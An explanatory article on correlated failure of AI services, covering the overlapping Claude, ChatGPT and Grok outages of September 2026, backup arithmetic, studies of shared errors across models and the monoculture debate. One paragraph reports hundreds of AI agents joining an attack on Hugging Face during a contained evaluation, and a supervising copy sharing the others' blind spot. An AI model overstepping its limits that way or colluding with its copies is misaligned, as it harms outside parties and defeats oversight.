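# Resilience against correlated AI failure

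## What correlated AI failure is

Correlated AI failure happens when several AI systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Many organizations now run part of their work on models from a handful of providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them. Those providers share data centers, chips, network suppliers and training methods. A fault in something shared can therefore stop many organizations at once or give them all the same wrong answer. Backups are the usual protection against a breakdown, but correlation makes them less effective because they tend to fail when people need them.

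### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed within an hour and a half of one another: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at about 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex followed at about 14:43. Outages at any one of these companies are common, as Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three to go down together.

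Each company gave its own explanation. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, a fault in how requests reach its servers, and said it had a fix in place by 15:17. But the monitoring company Pulsetic recorded in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) that OpenAI kept an incident open on the same two products until 16:55.

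Anthropic told Gizmodo only that "an infrastructure issue" had caused a partial outage. According to the log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Anthropic reported at 13:41 that it had identified the cause, a quarter of an hour after its first public notice, but the errors did not end until 16:16. Several models failed at first, and by 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had raised error rates.

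SpaceXAI said an outage at its Memphis compute center had taken Grok down for about three and a half hours, and it apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not disclose what had gone wrong, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and counted 93 minutes when all three were down together. That count runs from the start of OpenAI's problems to the end of Anthropic's, so it includes an hour after OpenAI said it had fixed the fault. The overlap is 34 minutes if the count stops at the fix. Some requests still got through during both windows because the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic did not affect every user or every model.

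The Memphis statement drew attention because Anthropic is a tenant there. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with SpaceX to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. A single fault in Memphis could therefore have hit both Grok and Claude, and this explanation is tempting because their outages began seven minutes apart.

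The evidence for it is thin, though. Anthropic has not linked its outage to Memphis. SpaceXAI also has more than one data center in the area. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which Musk said he was willing to lease out Colossus 1 because the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Constantin, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. Grok may well run in a different building from the machines that Anthropic rents. Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site could take down some models and spare others, but a bad software change could just as easily do the same. In the days after the outages, Xinhua and CircleID both reported that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

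### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

The unresolved case is useful because three different mechanisms could have produced it.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because of one shared fault. If Grok and Claude both relied on the same power or network equipment in Memphis and it broke, the resulting outages would be a common-cause failure. OpenAI (2026), for example, attributed a July outage across several of its products to failed maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider.

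In a cascade, one system's failure overloads or misleads the next. People who cannot reach Claude or Grok open ChatGPT instead, and the extra traffic could push ChatGPT past its capacity. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that activity rose at Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during an earlier ChatGPT outage. OpenAI is also vulnerable to overload, as in July, when a routing change sent too much traffic to too few servers. On 3 September, ChatGPT failed last, 80 minutes after Claude, which fits a cascade but is weak evidence for one. OpenAI reported a routing error and did not mention a surge in traffic, which a cascade would require.

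The remaining possibility is that separate faults overlapped by chance. If OpenAI's explanation is complete, ChatGPT's outage that morning was a coincidence, whatever connected Claude's outage to Grok's. ChatGPT and Claude had been down at the same time before, on 20 April, as LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported.

When a customer has no working model, it hardly matters at that moment whether the providers failed through a common cause, a cascade or coincidence. CircleID makes this point about organizations that rely entirely on switching between a few outside providers, since separate failures in the same window leave them as stuck as a shared failure would. The mechanism matters a great deal for preventing the next outage, though. A second provider helps against a common cause only if it does not depend on the same equipment, and against a cascade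 only if it has room for the first provider's customers, all arriving within minutes. Ordinary backups work best against coincidental failures, and adding another independent backup makes it rarer for all of them to fail at once.

### Failures that users notice and failures they miss

All of the 3 September outages were availability failures, in which a service stops or refuses to answer and its users notice. Software can also detect the error message and send the request elsewhere, which is called failover, and staff know they have to act.

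In a correctness failure, the service keeps answering but the answers are wrong. Suppose a hundred insurers use one model to read claim forms, and an update makes the model confuse two date formats. No error message appears, and failover does not start because the software has detected no failure. Each insurer sees a few odd claims that look like ordinary clerical errors, and only someone who could compare all hundred insurers would see the pattern. The wrong answers may spread into payments, letters and other companies' records before anyone questions them.

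The mechanisms from the previous section also apply to AI. A flaw in training is a common cause when a hundred companies use the model that has it. A wrong answer can also cascade if a second AI system takes it as input and builds on it. Algorithmic monoculture is the situation in which many decision-makers use the same model, or models that err alike. A company that switches providers gets a different data center, but it may not get different mistakes. Researchers have measured whether it does.

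Another kind of correlated failure occurs when many AI agents running on the same model misbehave together. An agent runs commands, sends messages and changes files without a person approving each step. Copies of one model have the same trained parameters, so a situation that leads one copy to break its instructions is likely to lead others to do the same. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be a contained security evaluation. A team of human employees under the same pressure would normally include someone who refused to take part or reported the misconduct. Having many copies of a model gives much less assurance that one of them will do so, and a copy assigned to supervise the others may share their blind spot.

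### What correlation does to a backup

A short calculation shows how much protection correlation removes. Take two systems, each of which is down with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both are down at the same moment is

p² + r·p(1−p)

The first term is the answer for independent systems. The second is the covariance, the part that comes from failing together. (It follows from the definition of correlation. Write each system as a variable that equals 1 when it is down and 0 when it works. Its variance is p(1−p), and correlation is covariance divided by variance, so the covariance is r·p(1−p). The joint probability is the product of the two averages, p², plus the covariance.)

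If each system is down 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and their failures are independent, both are down 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes over a year of continuous use. With r = 0.3, both are down 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307 of the time, or about 27 hours a year.

Dividing the joint probability by *p* gives the chance that the backup is down when the main system fails and the customer needs it. For a backup that works 99% of the time on average, that chance is 1% if the two systems fail independently and about 31% if r = 0.3.

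Ordinary faults can produce a correlation of 0.3. Two systems reach roughly that value if three in ten of each one's failures come from a fault that hits both, such as an outage at a shared data center, and the rest are independent. Making each system more reliable does not remove the problem. If both providers halve their downtime to 0.5% and the correlation stays at 0.3, both are still down at once about 15 times in 10,000, which is fifteen times as often as the original pair would have been if they were independent. In this example, removing the shared fault prevents far more simultaneous outages than improving each system separately.

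The formula covers only two systems with equal failure rates. It does not extend to three without more information, because the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all three fail together. The value of 0.3 for *r* is only an illustration, and one morning of failures is not enough to estimate the true figure for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT.

### Reliability, redundancy, robustness and resilience

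People often use these four words interchangeably, but the later argument depends on the differences between them. A hospital, for example, might use an AI service to turn doctors' dictation into written notes.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job over a stated period. A hospital's transcription service is reliable if it transcribes 999 of every 1,000 dictations in a month without a fault. Redundancy is spare capacity to do the same job. The hospital has redundancy if it pays for a second service it can switch to. Robustness is the ability to keep working properly in bad conditions. The service is robust if its transcripts stay accurate when an alarm sounds behind the doctor.

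Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a failure and recover afterwards. Suppose both services stop at noon. The hospital is resilient if doctors write their notes on paper, the pharmacy accepts them, patients get the right drugs, and clerks enter the backlog that evening.

A hospital can have the first three and still lack resilience. They may even reduce its resilience if the service works so well for so long that nobody keeps the paper forms. On 3 September, a company that could switch between Claude and ChatGPT had redundancy, but its resilience depended on what its staff could still do after 14:43.

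### How often AI services fail

The most widely reported count of AI service disruptions comes from Ookla, which measures internet performance and runs Downdetector, a site where people report service problems. Ookla found six major disruption days across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026).

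Ookla used 471 days of US reports, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a day as a major disruption day for a service if the service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Ookla*, 2026). The full data set contains about 3.7 million reports, including those for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Some real deterioration seems likely given an eightfold rise in a year, but how much is hard to say. The count measures complaints, and nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* rightly warns against treating it as a measure of uptime. A service with more users gets more complaints about the same fault, and Claude's use was growing very fast. Morningstar gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion by the time of the SpaceX deal. If Ookla took each median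 over the whole period, growth alone would push later days over the threshold. The threshold also differs by service, so 39 days for Claude against two for ChatGPT does not mean that Claude was down twenty times as much.

User reports are also poor evidence of cause. A prompt that gets no answer looks the same to the user whether the fault lies in the model, the login service or a cloud company's network. Sometimes the reports are weak evidence that a service failed at all. On 3 September people reported trouble with Google's Gemini as well, and some news outlets wrote of a four-provider outage, but CircleID found no acknowledgement from Google and no matching event in Google's cloud status history.

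The total of 51 also doesn't measure how often services failed together, because it adds up each service's bad days separately. Claude had 39 bad days and Gemini had seven in a 90-day quarter, so if their failures were independent, about three dates would be bad for both by chance (39 × 7 ÷ 90). A shared bad date is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Three services failing within the same hour and a half is much rarer, but testing that for correlation would require start and end times for every outage at every provider.

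The largest gap in the count is correctness failures. People go to Downdetector when a service stops, but they have no reason to when it gives them a plausible wrong answer. If several models give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error either.

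## Do different models fail independently?

A second model protects against wrong answers only if it gets different questions wrong. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models, and researchers still use one of their experiments as the standard test for it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Every version runs on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Voting greatly reduces failures if the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a million runs.

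In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Twenty-seven versions passed a screening of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

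Each program was very good on its own. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases (derived from the paper's test statistic). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

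Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defended it. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and originally made only a modest claim, that voting might still help, though less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written by separate teams would fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to be hard for every team.

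Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the failure rate of a typical program. If two people write programs separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if the models fail independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty and is zero only when all inputs are equally hard.

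Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. In the formula for backups in the previous section, the correlation *r* is about 0.1, even though the two programs have only the problem they solve in common.

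The same reasoning applies to two systems that tend to miss different flaws. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the chance that a flaw gets past both as the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between how hard flaws are for one system to catch and how hard they are for the other. The covariance shrinks if the second system works by a different method, and it can become negative. Littlewood and Miller had already shown in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that deliberately using different methods makes simultaneous failures rarer. This is a reason to pair a language model, where possible, with a different kind of check, such as a fixed accounting rule or a mathematical proof checker, although such tools catch only some kinds of error.

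### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of 200-case screening. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

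Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The mistake was avoidable, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

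Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one member makes. But two members with the circle mistake outvote the third, and the worst groups failed 419 times, roughly as often as a single program with that mistake.

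### How often language models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models. It uses the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford one. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

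When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average. Most of these questions had ten options, and random picks among the wrong ones would have matched 13% of the time. On the Stanford questions, which had four options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. One pair on the Stanford leaderboard, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

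Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two strangers who both missed a question with a clever trap would also choose the same wrong option more than 33% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that models share errors, but it overstates how much of this is specific to AI.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 13 percentage points more of the questions they both got wrong than an average pair did. A likely reason is that better models stop making careless mistakes of their own, so their remaining errors are on hard questions. But a faulty answer key would have the same effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error,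 and this happens more often as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would turn down, so the gap may reflect shared good judgment as well as shared errors.

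These models are now old. The Stanford set, for example, includes Llama 3.2, which came out in 2024. The best recent evidence comes from programming and supports the same conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reports on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. A program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test.

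The average program was reliable on 88% of problems, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that this gain was 44% of what the vote would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to roughly 95%. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so asking one model to solve a problem in Python and again in Java gives little protection.

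### A different model or a different company?

An organization that wants a second opinion can use another model from the same company or one from a different company. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the two choices separately. In the main experiment, one AI agent did part of a task and handed it to a second, and a fixed program scored both agents across 18,000 tasks. When the two agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing one from another company made no significant further difference, although the researchers had predicted it would.

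Some of the 90% may come from cascading errors, since the second agent works from the first agent's output. But that alone wouldn't explain why changing the model helps.

Kim and colleagues did find that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. The difference was about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and about 2 points on the Stanford one. In a third test, in which 20 models rated résumés, the effect was also small, and it was not statistically significant. An effect of this size is easy to miss without hundreds of models, so the two results are compatible. Most of the benefit comes from changing the model, and changing the company as well adds little.

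Models from different companies may not fail independently, because they can still have a lot in common. Ghanem's list of what two models can share includes training data, an ancestor model, safety training, the surrounding software and the specification they work from. Using models from different companies guarantees, at most, that their safety training differs. Both companies have probably trained on much of the same public text, and both may have built on the same open-weight model, which anybody can download and adapt.

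All of this concerns correctness failures. A backup model from another company with spare capacity protects against availability failures far better than a second model from the same company.

### When every model is wrong

Models can be combined by voting or by routing, in which software decides which model should answer each question. Both methods return an answer that one of the models gave, so both fail whenever every model is wrong. If that happens on a share β of questions, no such method can be right on more than 1 − β of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits this ceiling to earlier work on combining classifiers and adds a way to estimate it from a sample of graded questions. The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that reads the models' answers and then writes a new one.

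Comparing models two at a time cannot reveal β. In both pools below, three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions. Each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one question.

| Question | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | nobody |

In pool 1, all three models miss question 1, so no method of choosing among their answers can score more than 75%. In pool 2, at least one model is right on every question, so someone who always knew which model to trust would score 100%. Yet majority voting gets three questions right in pool 1 and only one in pool 2, because two wrong models outvote the correct one on the other three questions.

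Chen graded 67 models from 21 providers and reported in June 2026 that all of them failed some of the same questions. He then audited those questions and published the corrections in September in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, every model had seemed to fail the same 17 questions. Sixteen of them had grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that the grading software could not match to any response, and the other involved a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 out of 330.

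The audit found almost no shared blind spots elsewhere either. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, one question in 124 was answered wrongly by every model, and independent raters thought it was ambiguous. Chen also asked 54 graduate-level science questions without answer options, and at least one model got each of them right. When all five AI judges had to accept an answer for it to count as correct, four of those questions were missed by every model.

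These results are encouraging, but zero out of 330 is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, and a sample of 54 questions could miss a rate of 5%. A pool of 67 models is also far larger than most organizations would use, and with fewer models, it is more common for all of them to be wrong. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three models on 200 radiology questions. Without reference material, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions.

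### Knowing which model to trust

Voting gains little even when some model almost always has the right answer, because a correct model can be in the minority, as in pool 2, and the user can't tell when this has happened.

Wind and colleagues found that their groups of three were less accurate than their best member. Nogueira's gain from 88% to 91% is consistent with this, because 88% is the average across programs, not the best program's result. Voting can make a group of similar models more accurate than their average, but it can also reduce a strong model's accuracy to that of the weaker ones. An organization that knows which model is best for its work may do better using only that model.

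Routing has the same problem. Chen tried using GPT-5-mini as a router by showing it each question and a summary of every model's strengths. It picked the best overall model every time, which is no better than having no router.

Comparing answers is more useful for detecting a possible error than for choosing the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, on which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land with backup procedures. Swedish railways used two programs for signaling and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

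An insurer could do the same by paying a claim when two models agree and sending it to a person when they differ. This catches errors that only one model makes, but it takes staff time. The insurer would still need people to check a random sample of the claims the models agree on, in case both made the same mistake.

### Measuring diversity before relying on it

The most direct test is to run the models on several hundred of the organization's own past cases with known answers. If model A is wrong on 10% of cases and model B on 8%, both would be wrong on about 0.8% if their errors were independent. A much higher share means that B is a weak check on A. Given Chen's audit, it is worth reading every case that all the models missed before drawing conclusions, since the answer key may be wrong.

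Ghanem proposes comparing two miss rates when one model reviews another's work. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the flaws that engineers planted in some code but 30% of the flaws that the other model introduced itself. The ratio of 3 means that the reviewer is worse at catching the other model's mistakes than the planted ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently.

A badly chosen statistic can make models look more alike than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77. But two forecasters who answer 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure because they face the same outcomes, so part of the 0.77 comes from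 the method itself.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for a different distortion, which is that models may agree on a wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question leads models to the same wrong answer, and counted only the pair's agreement beyond that estimate.

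They also tried to predict shared errors without graded questions. They collected the models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much better a file-compression program did on two models' texts together than separately, which shows how many patterns the texts share. The most different pairs by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but they still shared more errors than chance would produce. Comparing the meaning of the texts predicted almost nothing. The link between compression and shared errors is modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for ability and meaning, so the method is better suited to shortlisting pairs than to approving one.

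Testing for independence also becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million cases, and confirming that rate would take hundreds of millions of cases. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

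Random test cases are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failure. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure the diversity of a pool of models as the number of different attacks needed to break a given share of them, divided by the size of the pool. Suppose an attacker wants to break 17 of 20 models. The score is 1/20, or 0.05, if one malicious input works on all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, if each model needs its own attack.

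One study estimated how distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, affects the number of attacks needed to break a pool of language models. Pools distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude Opus model took fewer attacks to break, by these estimates, than the same pools before distillation. The study relied on estimates because nobody can try every possible combination of attacks, and its method assumes an attacker with full access to the models.

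Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues showed the effect more clearly in a smaller experiment with 20 image classifiers trained to recognize handwritten digits. When they trained all 20 on labels from the same model, an attacker needed noticeably fewer distinct attacks to break 85% of them. But attacks on each classifier succeeded about as often as before, so a buyer who tested the classifiers one at a time would have missed the new weakness.

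## Diversity versus standardization

A hospital can test its own models for shared mistakes, but it can't control which models other hospitals buy. Even if each hospital in a region chooses sensibly, they may all pick the same model, and one outage would then affect them all. Some critics of algorithmic monoculture want laws to prevent this. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, quote a proposal to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a sector.

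The argument for such a rule has four steps:

1. Organizations that use the same model fail together.
2. Ten failures at once do more harm than ten failures at different times.
3. A buyer pays for its own downtime but not for the harm its choice adds to other people's, so buyers choose too little diversity.
4. A rule can correct this at a cost lower than the harm it prevents.

### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to write clinical notes. They can all use the best model, which is down 2% of the time, or ten independent models that are each down 3% of the time. Diversity means more downtime in total. On average 0.3 hospitals are down at any moment, compared with 0.2 if they share. But the shared model takes down all ten hospitals 2% of the time, while five or more of the independent models are down together only about 5 times in a million. (The chance that exactly *k* of the ten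 are down is C(10,k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 5 to 10.)

Whether ten organizations should share the best model or use ten different, less reliable ones depends on how harm grows with the number that fail at once. One hospital without its notes system can send patients to a neighbor, but ten hospitals can't if they all lose theirs together. Suppose the shared model fails 2% of the time, each independent model fails 3% of the time, and harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals down. The average harm is then 0.02 × 100 = 2 with the shared model and about 0.38 with the independent ones. Ten marketing teams that lose a drafting tool probably suffer only about ten times the harm that one team would, so they should all use the better model.

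The figure of 5 in a million also assumes that the models fail independently, and the evidence on language models gives little reason to expect that. The table shows how often five or more hospitals are down as the correlation between any two models rises, with each model still down 3% of the time. In the middle column, the correlation comes from a single fault that stops all ten models, such as a power failure at a shared data center. In the last column, the risk for all ten rises and falls together, as it might with demand for computing power (the calculation uses a beta distribution).

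| Correlation | One fault stops all ten | Risk rises and falls for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.35% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes a large failure roughly 600 times as likely as with independent models, but about a sixth as likely as with the shared model. At 0.3, diversity may gain almost nothing, since the chance of a large failure is 1.7%, close to the shared model's 2%, and the hospitals have 50% more downtime.

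Splitting users between two models can make large outages more common than if everyone shared one, even though total outages become rarer. If ten hospitals share a model that is down 3% of the time, all ten lose it together 3% of the time. If five of them switch to a second model that fails independently and just as often, at least five hospitals are without a working model 5.9% of the time, about twice as often as before, but all ten are without one only 0.09% of the time. With three such models, split four, three and three, at least five hospitals are without a working model only 0.26% of the time, because two models have to fail at once.

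### The dispute over Microsoft

Computer security experts debated diversity versus standardization twenty years ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

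Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why popular software suffers more from viruses. Attackers prefer a target that many people use, and an infection spreads faster when the next machine probably runs the same program. The first reason applies directly to AI, because a prompt that breaks the most popular model works on the most victims.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found several weaknesses in its case in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Hospitals that share a model can likewise differ in how they instruct it and check its work, so a wrong answer need not do the same damage everywhere. These differences help much less when the model is down.

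Schneier also thought the argument underrated the drawbacks of diversity, because experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. He doubted that a second system would help much, because "two is little better than one." The case of the hospitals split into two groups of five supports this doubt.

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to require nearly identical software on all new desktop computers, and two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, held a workshop on the risks. Their findings, published in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, supported the plan. The experts believed that most break-ins exploited mistakes in how people set up their machines, and that specialists could get one standard setup right. They had no data to confirm this, because any such data was probably classified.

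Uniformity also saves money because administrators have fewer systems to manage and people who move to another unit need less retraining. It can make faults easier to find, too. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that identical copies of a program watch for errors and attacks and warn one another. A hundred insurers using the same model could do something similar by pooling their unusual cases.

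The workshop also found that diversity can help attackers. Machines on the same network often trust each other, so an attacker who gets into one can move on to the rest, and a mix of systems offers more ways in. The ten hospitals have the same problem if they share patient records. At least one of ten independent models is failing 26% of the time, compared with 2% for the shared model. If a failing model writes wrong notes that the other nine hospitals read and act on, diversity causes errors to enter the shared records more often.

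But the experts expected attackers to respond to a standard setup by looking for flaws in the software itself, and uniformity makes those flaws more dangerous. Their remedy was automated diversity, in which each copy of a program arranges its memory differently. An attack that depends on the exact arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with this kind of variation is a sensible defense. Microsoft had by then added it to Windows Vista, which Geer saw as vindicating his own view. Both sides ended up supporting one product with random differences between copies.

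Automated diversity turns some break-ins into crashes. That may be a good tradeoff for a hospital, because staff notice a crash and can switch to paper. The workshop warned that it is a bad one for military command, where the system has to stay up.

AI developers might reduce correlated errors by training several models from one data set. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this makes it rare for all the models to be wrong about the same person. If a mistake comes from random choices made during training, training again with new random choices helps, and for some training methods the chance that every model is wrong falls exponentially with the number of models.

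Diversity among models doesn't help if the mistake comes from the data. Suppose a group makes up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on such a sample may reject the group's qualified members. With 500 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. The proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they only hint at what would work for large language models.

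### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a model can do harm even when the model does not fail.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or buy an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The theorem needs two conditions:

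- When two independent lists of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the top name on a list is still better, on average, than the second name on it. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first two candidates on one list and σ₁ is the value of the first on the other.
- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate list.

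Under these conditions, however good the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm should buy regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither bought it.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If both firms use it, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the shared list. Its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking, which is worth more by the first condition. The proof then increases the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator does better when its rival also uses an evaluator than when its rival uses the algorithm, so both firms would be better off without the algorithm. But if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate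 than this, using it becomes each firm's best choice whatever its rival does.

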